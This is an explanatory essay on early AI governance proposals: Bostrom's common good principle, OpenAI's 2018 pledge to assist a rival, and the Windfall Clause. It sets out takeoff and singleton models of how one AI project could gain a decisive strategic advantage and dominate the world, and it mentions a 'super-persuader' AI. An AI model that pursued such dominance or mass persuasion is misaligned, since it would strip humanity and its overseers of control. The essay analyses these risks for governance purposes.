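# The Common Good Principle, OpenAI's Pledge to Assist a Rival, and the Windfall Clause

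## Why early AI governance expected one project to lead

Between 2014 and 2020, people concerned with the long-run governance of artificial intelligence (AI) wrote several proposals in case one company, state or research group pulled far ahead of all the others. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, proposed a common good principle that whoever builds AI far beyond human ability should build it only for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Windfall Clause of 2020 was a plan for AI firms to commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits.

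These proposals are based on the expectation that one project will lead, and that its lead may matter more than a lead in any earlier technology. Much of the reasoning is Bostrom's, and it depends on how long the last stretch of AI development takes and how far ahead, in time, the leader is when that stretch begins.

### Superintelligence, takeoff and singleton

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including science, general wisdom and social skill. This excludes Deep Blue, which was good only at chess, and the scientific community, whose members are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival, because it could do research faster than people, design weapons able to disarm a nuclear power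 safely, and easily copy itself onto any available hardware.

The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measures it from when a machine matches one ordinary adult to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. Between these points is the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. A rougher division is enough for the question of who leads, with a fast takeoff lasting days to months and a slow one lasting years or decades.

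Why expect it to be short? Write I for a system's intelligence, O for the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R for what Bostrom calls recalcitrance, meaning how hard the system is to improve. Then

dI/dt = O / R

At first, people supply nearly all of O. After the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in I also raises O. In Bostrom's example, human effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover capability has grown a thousandfold. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that R keeps falling in inverse proportion to I, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. If R stays constant and the system does all the work, the same equation gives ordinary exponential growth, which could be quick or slow. Bostrom offered the numbers only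 as an illustration and conceded that nobody knew how R behaves in the range that matters. He still thought that a takeoff lasting years or less was more likely than one lasting decades.

A project far enough ahead at the end of a takeoff would have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a technological or other lead big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. It might then form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves people alone, or even a moral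 code that the whole world had adopted and enforced on itself. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but he did not assume it would be good. Unlike a single bad state, a bad singleton would have no other states around it to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants.

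The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have been in a position to impose a world order. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead offered, in the Baruch Plan of 1946, to put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin, who saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union, refused. Bostrom suspects that a future leader would show less restraint, because the harm and risk of taking over fall as the lead grows. A state that could disarm every rival without killing anyone would be more tempted to do so than the United States was in 1946.

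### The timing argument

On a first analysis, a project gets that far ahead if its lead over the runner-up is longer than the takeoff, because it then finishes the takeoff alone.

Suppose one project reaches human-level AI six months before its nearest rival, and each project's takeoff from there to superintelligence lasts three months. If the leader's takeoff starts on 1 January, it has a superintelligence by the end of March, while the runner-up's takeoff does not start until July. From April through June, the leader has the only superintelligence in the world, and its nearest rival has yet to build a machine that matches an ordinary adult.

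If the takeoff instead lasts three years, the runner-up starts in month 6, and both projects are in takeoff for the next thirty months. When the leader finishes, the runner-up is six months from finishing. Other projects may well be in takeoff too.

Bostrom argues that one project can still dominate when the takeoff lasts longer than its lead. In his example, the lead is again six months and the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and then three months of much steeper growth. The leader finishes in month 12. The runner-up, having started in month 6, reaches the crossover only in month 15. Although the two takeoffs overlap by six months, the leader has three months after finishing before its rival begins the steep part, and Bostrom judges that enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

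So the lead has to exceed only the steep last stretch of the takeoff, which may be a small part of the whole. In a three-year takeoff with the same proportions as Bostrom's example, the leader would reach the crossover after 27 months and finish nine months later. A runner-up six months behind would reach the crossover three months before the leader finished. If the last stretch took only three of the 36 months, the runner-up would reach the crossover three months after the leader finished, as in the one-year case.

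All of this assumes that the runner-up cannot catch up by copying. Bostrom accepts that imitation usually helps those behind, and that governments may tax a front-runner, break it up or seize it. But he doubts that these effects slow the leader more and more as its lead grows. A follower that falls too far back may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to copy it, and a leader whose work is done by AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

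### How large leads have been

For the size of the lead, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. His approximate gaps between the first power and the second are these:

| Technology | First | Gap to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
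| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

The leader would have finished a three-month takeoff alone in five of the six cases, a one-year takeoff in three, and a three-year takeoff in two, with the fusion bomb an exact tie at three years. No leader would have finished a ten-year takeoff alone. Whether a lead of the usual size is decisive or harmless therefore depends almost entirely on the speed of the takeoff, the factor about which least is known.

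Shulman (2011) had already made a similar argument from the dates of the first five nuclear powers' first tests: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Espionage sped up the Soviet test, and Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Shulman argued that if AI sped up progress enough, gaps of this length would let the leading power secure a monopoly far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear one.

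Six superpower contests are thin evidence about software, since most of them involved rockets and bombs. Bostrom used cryptography as a closer comparison. Academic researchers published two central ideas of public-key encryption in 1976 and 1978, but it later emerged that British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. They had secretly held a lead of several years in a field that required no factories. Bostrom thought that ideas now spread faster than they did when China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years, but he still expected some gap between projects because some would have better staff or happen to find better ideas.

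Critics mostly questioned whether AI would advance so quickly. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano granted that very fast change would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Part of his doubt was about size, since a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest share of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

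Kokotajlo (2019), an AI forecaster who set out to rebut this view, wrote that its holders expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft spreading growth over many factions and coalitions forming against whoever is ahead. Bostrom's one-year case partly answers this, since growth can be continuous and shared and still end with a wide gap if the last stretch is steep. Whether a coalition could form in the few months left again depends on speed. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a plan for slowing the approach to superintelligence. One of them, Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wanted it to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". On Bostrom's analysis, a transition of about a year could end with or without one project far ahead.

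### Three questions about the leader

Anyone who accepts this argument will worry more about the one developer that takes the lead than about AI developers in general, though nobody yet knows which developer that will be. They will ask whom it will serve, how its rivals should treat it, and who will get the gains.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to make AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people empowered by such AI use it for the common good. Solving the first would not solve the second, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would serve whoever gave it orders. Bostrom therefore measures a project by the number of people whose wishes control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction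 and building operation. Scientists and engineers made the bomb, but the military controlled the scientists, the government directed the military, and the government answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. A private laboratory might answer to far fewer people. Bostrom proposes the common good principle in response to the political problem.

A project that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to make its system safe. Bostrom gives the example of a finished system that needs six more months of safety work. A project with a six-month lead has just enough time to do it, but one with a two-month lead must either skip some of the work or let a less careful competitor pass. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn add in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016) that racing developers would put less into safety research and avoid safeguards that slow a system down. If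 the rivals stop, the leader has as long as it needs, which is what OpenAI's pledge to assist was meant to achieve. Elon Musk had given nearly the opposite reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. He wanted as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could hold an "AI superpower". Bostrom objected that open sharing would narrow the gaps between competitors and take away the leader's chance to pause.

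Bostrom argued in 2003 that every human being, at least, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He thought ensuring that nobody was left out mattered more than the exact division, because the benefits would be so vast that even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life. The Windfall Clause addresses the same question in financial terms.

The expectation of a fast takeoff also explains why all three were commitments made in advance. If people had only days to act, they could do little except carry out what they had already prepared.

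### Domination and mere riches

Talk of a single leader mixes two different premises. The stronger is that one project can come to dominate the world, and the weaker is that one or a few firms earn enormous profits from AI while governments, armies and courts carry on as before.

The weak form requires no particular speed of takeoff, and several firms can satisfy it at once, so it fits the race between a handful of companies that Ferguson (2026) describes. The weak form is not certain either, because competitors may catch up and push prices down. RAND, the American research institute, has published a report on when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people are paid for) brings lasting economic dominance and when it brings only temporary gains. Great wealth also does not lead to domination by itself. Christiano thought an economically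 dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to someone with an army than to start seizing the world's resources and get away with it.

The common good principle depends most on the premise that one project would dominate, because if there were several comparable powers, the others could check a winner that served only itself. OpenAI's pledge requires only a leader that its rivals can recognise while there is still time to help. A takeoff of a few days would leave no time to change sides, and during one that lasted decades the lead might change several times. The Windfall Clause does not require a single leader, because if three firms each made enormous profits, all three could owe money under it.

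## The common good principle

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity", and that its development should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". He called this the common good principle. It comes at the end of chapter 14, after several pages on why rival AI projects would do better to work together. Bostrom offered it as something people could adopt at once, while a formal worldwide project was still a long way off.

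Bostrom allowed firms to go on making money from AI, although the word "only" in the principle, taken literally, would forbid a project that made its shareholders rich as well as helping everyone else. In an endnote, he also left open whether people might own superintelligent systems or their code after superintelligence arrives. His main concern was the political and legal order that would follow. How superintelligence first arrives may determine that order, and he wanted people to choose it for everyone's good. The principle would therefore bar a company from using its lead to shape that order for its own benefit.

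"All of humanity" includes people who had no part in building or funding the system and who live far from the country that built it. Under the endnote, developers should also give due weight to the well-being of animals and other sentient beings, including digital minds. The phrase does not require equal shares. If everyone got a long and comfortable life and the founders got a galaxy each, the founders could argue that they had kept to the principle.

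The phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" limits who may decide what counts as a benefit. Bostrom did not want a developer to substitute private moral intuitions for those of the wider moral community. He considered the principle consistent with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. On that reading, the relevant ideals are those people would come to share, even if few hold them today.

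### The 2003 version

Bostrom had made much the same point to the designers of the machine eleven years earlier, in 2003, when he argued that a superintelligence should have philanthropy as its top goal. He described two ways they could fail. A well-meaning team could make a mistake and build a system that turns the earth into paperclip factories. Or the team could make no technical mistake and build a system that serves only its creators or the people who commissioned it. Either outcome would probably be permanent, because a system with a definite top goal would be less likely to achieve that goal if it switched to another, and so has a reason to keep it.

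The 2014 principle is a rule for developers, sponsors and governments, who can sign up to it years before anyone knows how to give a machine a goal. Bostrom had also changed his mind about timing since 2003, when he concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. By 2014 he saw strong reasons to think a later arrival would be safer, since it would leave more time to work out how to control such a system. A later arrival would also leave more time for a norm to spread.

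### Why the winner should share

Bostrom argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence puts everybody in danger, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everybody gets some of the gains if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of the risk. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for being exposed to a danger, as well as for any harm that results. This matters most where later payment is impossible because the victim is dead or the culprit has no money.

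This supports only a weaker version of the principle. Compensation should match the risk, so if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, the girl would be owed very little. A share of the gains is also not the same as consent, since she would still have run a risk that other people chose for her. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they create for others, could discourage useful work. Fairness entitles everyone who bears the risk to some compensation, but the amount depends on the probability of catastrophe, about which people disagree widely.

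Bostrom argues that even a winner who cares nothing for fairness has a reason to share, because the gains would be so large. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every person alive. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with more familiar quantities. For 5% of world output to give each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year, or $304 trillion in total, the world economy would have to reach about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries, and would take roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take around two hundred years, but they assume that superintelligence would bring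 far faster growth.

Some people would still want everything. Bostrom mentions those who care about rank, since only one person can be the richest in the world. Even the very rich might also want more computing power if it could give them a longer subjective life or a better mind. To a utilitarian who counts every happy life equally, a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one. But any of these people would lose very little by giving everyone else a small share, because a utilitarian who gives up 0.1% of the universe keeps 99.9% of it. The argument is good if people ask the winner for a guaranteed minimum, but much weaker if they ask for equal shares, because the winner would have to give up almost everything.

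It is weakest when a leader wants control. A ruler might have all the money he can use and want the whole world to live by his religion, or a government might want no other government ever to be able to oppose it. They might gladly give everyone a house and a good income, which would cost them almost nothing, but giving everyone a say would mean giving up the control they wanted. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people have limited appetites for power too, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That is probably true of most people, but those who rise to the top of a leading AI project, or of the government behind it, may well be exceptions.

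Bostrom noticed the gap and suggested in another endnote that an agreement to share could be about "influence on humanity's future" instead of dollars. This would fit the principle better, since a world where people are well fed but ruled by others hardly serves widely shared ideals. But it would undo the argument that sharing requires little sacrifice. A growing economy can make everyone richer at once, but one party can gain a larger share of influence over the future only if someone else's share shrinks.

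### Sharing and the race

Bostrom also thought a promise to share would make the race less dangerous. If everyone benefits no matter which project wins, people have less reason to fight over the winner, and a project that has convincingly promised to share should attract more supporters and fewer enemies.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a project can skip a safety check. If it keeps the check, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, and a system that it finishes has a 90% chance of being safe. If it skips the check, its chance of finishing first rises to 60%, but the chance that its system is safe falls to 80%. The rival's system has a 90% chance of being safe in either case. Let the project value its own safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a safe win by the rival at v. Then its prospects are worth

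keep the check: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v = 0.45 + 0.45v

skip the check: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 × v = 0.48 + 0.36v

If the loser gets nothing, v is 0 and the project does better by skipping the check. Once v is above one third, the project does better by keeping the check. In this example, the winner would have to share quite a lot to remove the temptation, but it would not have to share equally.

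How much a dividend raises v depends on what the project wants. Founders who want money will mind losing less if they expect a dividend from the winner. A government that dreads living under a rival's rule will put v near zero however large the dividend, and will race as before. The project must also trust the winner to pay. A share that makes losing half as good as winning gives v = 0.5, but if the project thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, v falls to 0.25 and skipping the check is again the better choice. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend a model of competing developers to include a promise to donate very large profits. They see two main obstacles: firms need a reason to join, and they need to believe that the others will keep their word.

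The calculation assumes that safety slows a project down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned this in *Superintelligence 28*, the online reading group's 2015 post on this chapter. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that a system designed to work closely with people for long periods might have to be safe to be useful. If he is right, the race is less dangerous to begin with, and sharing would do less to make it safer.

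### Agreeing before anyone leads

Bostrom wanted people to start early, while nobody knew who would develop superintelligence first. He called this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls. While it lasts, a promise to share works like insurance, which most people want. As superintelligence gets closer, the leading developer can see that it will be giving a share rather than receiving one. But a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to set up before most governments took superintelligence seriously, and it might speed up the technology. A moral norm avoids both problems because people can endorse it without negotiating a treaty or doing any research.

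Parties have never been equally uncertain about whether they will build the first superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues concede that some places are less likely than others to produce it. A country with no AI industry knows that it will not win, so it would benefit from the principle without ever having to give anything up. A company that puts its own chance at 60% is in a very different position, because the gamble in the example about power over ten lives is much more tempting at odds of 60% than at 10%.

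Early agreement is also easy because nobody has to give anything up yet. One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 28* said that everyone would support the principle until somebody had an advantage, and that whoever had it would then be unlikely to share, least of all with competitors or enemies. The reader thought the only hope was for the parties to tie their projects together so early and so tightly that none of them could cheat. This is a serious difficulty because firms have equally good reasons to sign such an early promise whether or not they intend to share, so outsiders can learn very little from their signatures. Bostrom admitted in his last chapter that pious words do not make a dangerous technology safe, but he hoped that people who keep repeating an idea might gradually come to believe it.

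### From promise to law

Bostrom expected the principle to spread in stages. Responsible people and organisations working on AI would adopt it first, as a voluntary moral commitment. The earlier they established that the potential of superintelligence belongs to everyone, the more time the idea would have to become entrenched. A wider group could then endorse it, and eventually states could write it into law and treaty. He thought a vague wording would be enough at first but would ultimately have to become a set of specific requirements that others could check.

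Bostrom sketched one such requirement, which he called a windfall clause. A firm would promise that all its profits up to some very high ceiling, "say, a trillion dollars annually", would go to shareholders and other claimants in the usual way. Anything above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, either in equal parts or by some other universal moral standard. Bostrom then put the world's yearly output at about $60 trillion, so the firm would have to earn about a sixtieth of that before it owed anything. He considered the promise practically free, because any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling and managers and investors normally ignore such remote possibilities.

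If eight billion people shared equally, a firm that made $1.5 trillion in a year would pay each of them about $62. A firm that made $10 trillion would pay each person $1,125, a large sum in a poor country but far too little to provide the good life for all that Bostrom had in mind. Payments could reach that level only if AI profits far exceeded the size of today's whole economy. He considered refinements, such as setting the ceiling per head or letting the winner keep more than an equal share of the excess to preserve its incentive to produce more. The Windfall Clause of 2020 replaced his single ceiling with a schedule of rising payments.

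Bostrom suggested a similar promise for states. If one country's output passed a very high fraction of the world's, perhaps 90%, it would distribute the excess evenly to everyone. A country with 89% of world output would owe nothing, even though it could probably dominate the rest of the world. Both versions turn "the benefit of all of humanity" into a sum that can be calculated, and neither addresses who holds power after superintelligence or whose ideals it serves.

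### The Asilomar wording

The principle received the most signatures in 2017, in a slightly different form. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar in California. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups then revised the text at the conference, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. The organisers kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those present.

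The last of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), titled "Common Good", reverses the two halves of Bostrom's sentence and adds a few words, so that superintelligence must be "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The added words name the two kinds of winner that people feared most. Two other principles cover all AI. Under "Shared Benefit", AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, which is a weaker goal than benefiting everyone. Under "Shared Prosperity", people should broadly share the wealth AI creates, to benefit all of humanity. In an interview with the institute, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended "Shared Prosperity" on safety grounds. He thought that people in a violent and unequal society were much more likely to misuse AI or handle it carelessly.

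The Asilomar list also deals with power, which Bostrom's windfall sketch left out. Under its "Non-subversion" principle, those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends. One contributor to the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) feared that early access to better decision-making tools would help dictators stay in power, and that longer lives would take away death as one of the strongest forces that redistribute power.

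By August 2018 more than 3,800 AI researchers and other experts had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). That month California's state senate passed, with no votes against, a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy (California Legislature, *23 Asilomar AI Principles*, 2018). This was a small step towards the legal stage that Bostrom had imagined, because a resolution of this kind places no duty on any developer. In 2023 the state assembly adopted the same endorsement again by 74 votes to none. The senate then sent it to a committee, the last action recorded by the California Legislature (2023).

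### One norm becomes several

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn took a different approach in their policy paper, first written in 2016 and revised in 2018. They wanted conclusions that people with very different politics could accept, so they argued about how priorities should shift without disputing where people start. Suppose you now give economic equality some weight X. They look for a rule f that determines the weight f(X) you should give it in a world where superintelligence is arriving, whether X is high or low. They compare the result to a vector field, which has an arrow at every point showing which way to move from there.

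Three of the resulting aims concern distribution. Universal benefit means that everyone alive during the transition gets some share of the benefits, in return for bearing the risk. Epsilon-magnanimity (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small amount) means satisfying a wide range of values whenever this would take only a minute fraction of the world's resources and nobody objects except to the use of resources. A basic income for everyone would qualify, and so might care for wild animals or a community's artistic project. Bostrom and colleagues most want to avoid a future in which those in charge give nothing. If a state is rich enough to give the whole world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, the difference between giving nothing and giving 0.1% matters far more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%.

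The third aim is continuity, which has no counterpart in Bostrom's original sentence. The transition should keep order, avoid concentrating wealth and power more than necessary, and avoid shuffling them at random among new owners. This makes the package easier for today's rich and powerful to accept, since they have the most to lose from a reshuffle, but it also makes the package more conservative. Someone who thinks the present distribution is deeply unjust can fully support the common good principle but has much less reason to want continuity.

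The aims can also conflict. One of the paper's efficiency aims is conditional stabilisation, which means that if the world is heading for a catastrophe that only drastic measures could stop, somebody should be able to take them, perhaps by forming a singleton. This requires a concentration of power, which continuity is meant to limit. The authors also want to protect digital minds from mistreatment, but such minds could copy themselves very quickly. The authors point out that a state that supports every child whose parents cannot would soon go bankrupt if parents could have any number of digital children. An equal payment to every person, as in Bostrom's windfall sketch, has the same weakness, because most of the money would go to whoever made the most copies.

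The paper is more precise than the principle about what a good outcome would include. But it would be much harder to fit into a list of principles for people to sign, and the paper acknowledges that someone else would have to turn its aims into concrete policies.

### A leader who claims to comply

Critics can fairly complain that the common good principle has no judge, test or penalty. Bill Hibbard made a related complaint about the Asilomar list within weeks of the conference, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He noted that the list required developers to explain harm and judicial decisions, and he found this much too narrow for systems whose actions will often be too complex and subtle for people to notice. If outsiders cannot find out what a system is for, they cannot tell whether it serves everyone.

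Bostrom replies that he offered a starting point and said it would need to be made more precise. This is reasonable, but the vagueness is also a large part of why so many people agreed. At Asilomar, a principle that one participant in nine opposed would have fallen below the 90% threshold. A rule that named an inspector, a sum of money or a sanction would have given many participants something to oppose. Making the principle more precise therefore means losing supporters, and it gets harder as the likely leaders become clear and can see what they would have to give up.

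There may also be few ideals that people widely share. Bostrom and colleagues point to international law, where there is general agreement that no state may practise slavery, torture or genocide, and where nearly every state has ratified the two main human rights covenants. But the two countries most often expected to lead in AI are exceptions. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

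Epsilon-magnanimity avoids part of this problem, because people can fund many ideals cheaply without agreeing on them. It works for values that compete only for resources, such as a nature reserve and a cathedral, which can each receive a fraction of a percent of them. But if one group wants everyone to be free to leave their religion and another wants nobody to be free to leave, no amount of money will satisfy both.

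The hardest case is a leader that sincerely believes it is serving humanity. Most founders of AI companies say they are, and a government that thinks its own system is the best in the world will expect everyone to gain when that system wins. Bostrom's endnote rules out a developer who follows private moral intuitions, but such a leader does not think of its ideals as private. Superintelligence could make the problem worse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any person or group into almost anything. Whoever controlled one could persuade people to adopt its ideals and then truthfully claim that those ideals were widely shared. Bostrom and colleagues respond that consent alone is not enough, and that people might need a capable AI adviser of their own before their agreement counted.

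In 2014, Bostrom was less worried about who checks the leader. He wrote that if a single government oversaw the winning project, its country might keep all the gains, and he ranked this below an outcome in which unaccountable altruists made sure that everyone benefited. That ranking makes sense if we know that the people in charge are altruists. The 2018 paper gives more weight to legitimacy, political participation and accountability, which outsiders can judge before they know the outcome.

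### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

Companies took up the part about benefiting all of humanity most readily. OpenAI is the easiest case to follow, because its nonprofit has to describe its mission on a yearly tax return. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected the wording for 2016 to 2024. These were the main changes:

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
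|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible; build AI with a larger community and share plans openly |
| 2018 | Removed the larger community and the open sharing of plans |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Made its mission to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity; replaced helping the world to build safe AI with developing it itself |
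| 2022 | Added that the AI should benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | Cut the statement to one sentence: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

The phrase "all of humanity" is closer to Bostrom's wording than anything in the earlier filings, but OpenAI left out the rest of his sentence. In these statements, it never mentioned widely shared ethical ideals or said it would build AI only for everyone's benefit. The closest it came to "only" was the line about having no need to generate a financial return, which it kept until 2023 and then cut.

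OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already described the company's mission in nearly the same words as the new sentence, so some of the cuts may have been meant only to tidy the wording. But the change did lower the standard. If AI made a few shareholders enormously rich and everyone else slightly better off, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had benefited all of humanity, but not that it had spread the benefits as evenly as possible.

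Unlike Bostrom's principle, the statement on a tax return is subject to a kind of official judgment. Willison notes that the American tax authority can use it to assess whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. An official who read the 2023 return could have asked OpenAI how widely and evenly it was distributing the benefits of AI. In the 2024 return, the only wording on distribution that the official could ask about is the word "all".

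## OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

On 9 April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of how it would pursue its mission. The Charter pledged that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The pledge applies if OpenAI is about to lose the race to advanced AI, whereas Bostrom's common good principle applies to whoever wins it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might turn into a race with too little time for safety precautions. It would count its mission as fulfilled even if somebody else built safe and beneficial AGI, provided that its own work had helped.

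### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". The natural standard is the rest of the Charter, which commits the company to using AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or concentrate power too much. But the term could also describe a project whose leaders think as OpenAI's do. A government laboratory that wanted everyone to benefit, but wanted a state rather than a company to decide how, might meet the Charter's standard even though its leaders disagreed with OpenAI's.

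"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude. A project can employ excellent safety researchers, worry constantly about risk, and still build a dangerous system because the problem is too hard for it. A stricter clause would have required evidence of safety as well as concern about it.

OpenAI put a number only on "comes close", writing that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the chance were the same every month, a project that only just met this condition would have a little under a 3% chance of finishing each month, a 29% chance of finishing within a year, and an 18% chance of still being unfinished after five years. The pledge could therefore take effect years before AGI or almost too late to help. The words "typical" and "might" also left OpenAI room to use a different trigger.

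The phrase "before we do" could mean that the rival must come close to building AGI first, or that the rival is likely to finish first. The difference matters if OpenAI reaches even odds of success in the spring and a rival reaches them in the autumn but then moves ahead. OpenAI would have to stand aside under the second reading but not under the first, because it was already close when the rival caught up. The second reading fits the pledge's purpose better, because both sides are most tempted to skip safety work in a close contest.

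"Stop competing" could mean giving up AGI research, or only giving up the attempt to reach AGI first while still selling products to the same customers. "Start assisting" could mean anything from answering questions to handing over staff, computers and code. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later gave a narrow reading, describing the clause as one about helping other organisations to advance safety. The company left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which was sensible in 2018, when nobody could know who the rival would be, but the rival would have to agree. A leader that did not want a competitor's staff near its system could refuse, in which case OpenAI could stop competing but could not assist.

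This clause does not mention a merger, although people often call it the merge-and-assist clause. In a draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI described itself as "willing to merge" with a value-aligned organisation, which is weaker than a commitment. A merger would also require the two companies to settle who controls the result, while assisting a company leaves it in charge.

The Charter's next principle is hard to reconcile with the pledge. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Until a rival qualifies, OpenAI therefore has to race about as hard as it can, which narrows the gap that would give the leader time to be careful. The best defence is that the pledge is useful only if OpenAI is near the front, since a promise to stop competing from a lab three years behind would not make the leader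 any safer.

### What the founders' emails show

OpenAI wrote that it had refined the Charter's strategy over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the company, whom it did not name. Better evidence of its thinking comes from the founders' emails, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's blog posts. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails.

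The closest match to the pledge is an email Greg Brockman wrote on 31 January 2018, less than ten weeks before the Charter. He was replying to Musk, who had told the other founders that day that OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman wrote that the company's biggest tool was the moral high ground. To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and make clear that it would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". This is most of the reasoning behind the pledge, although Brockman did not mention helping a competitor. The email also suggests that OpenAI wanted to look more trustworthy than richer rivals. OpenAI released the email during its dispute with Musk, when it had good reason to choose emails that made it look principled.

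Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April. Musk, who had left the board in February, answered "Sounds fine" within the hour. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, the draft defined AGI by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. OpenAI dropped the word "creative" before publication, so the trigger depends on machines that can do most paid work, whether creative or not.

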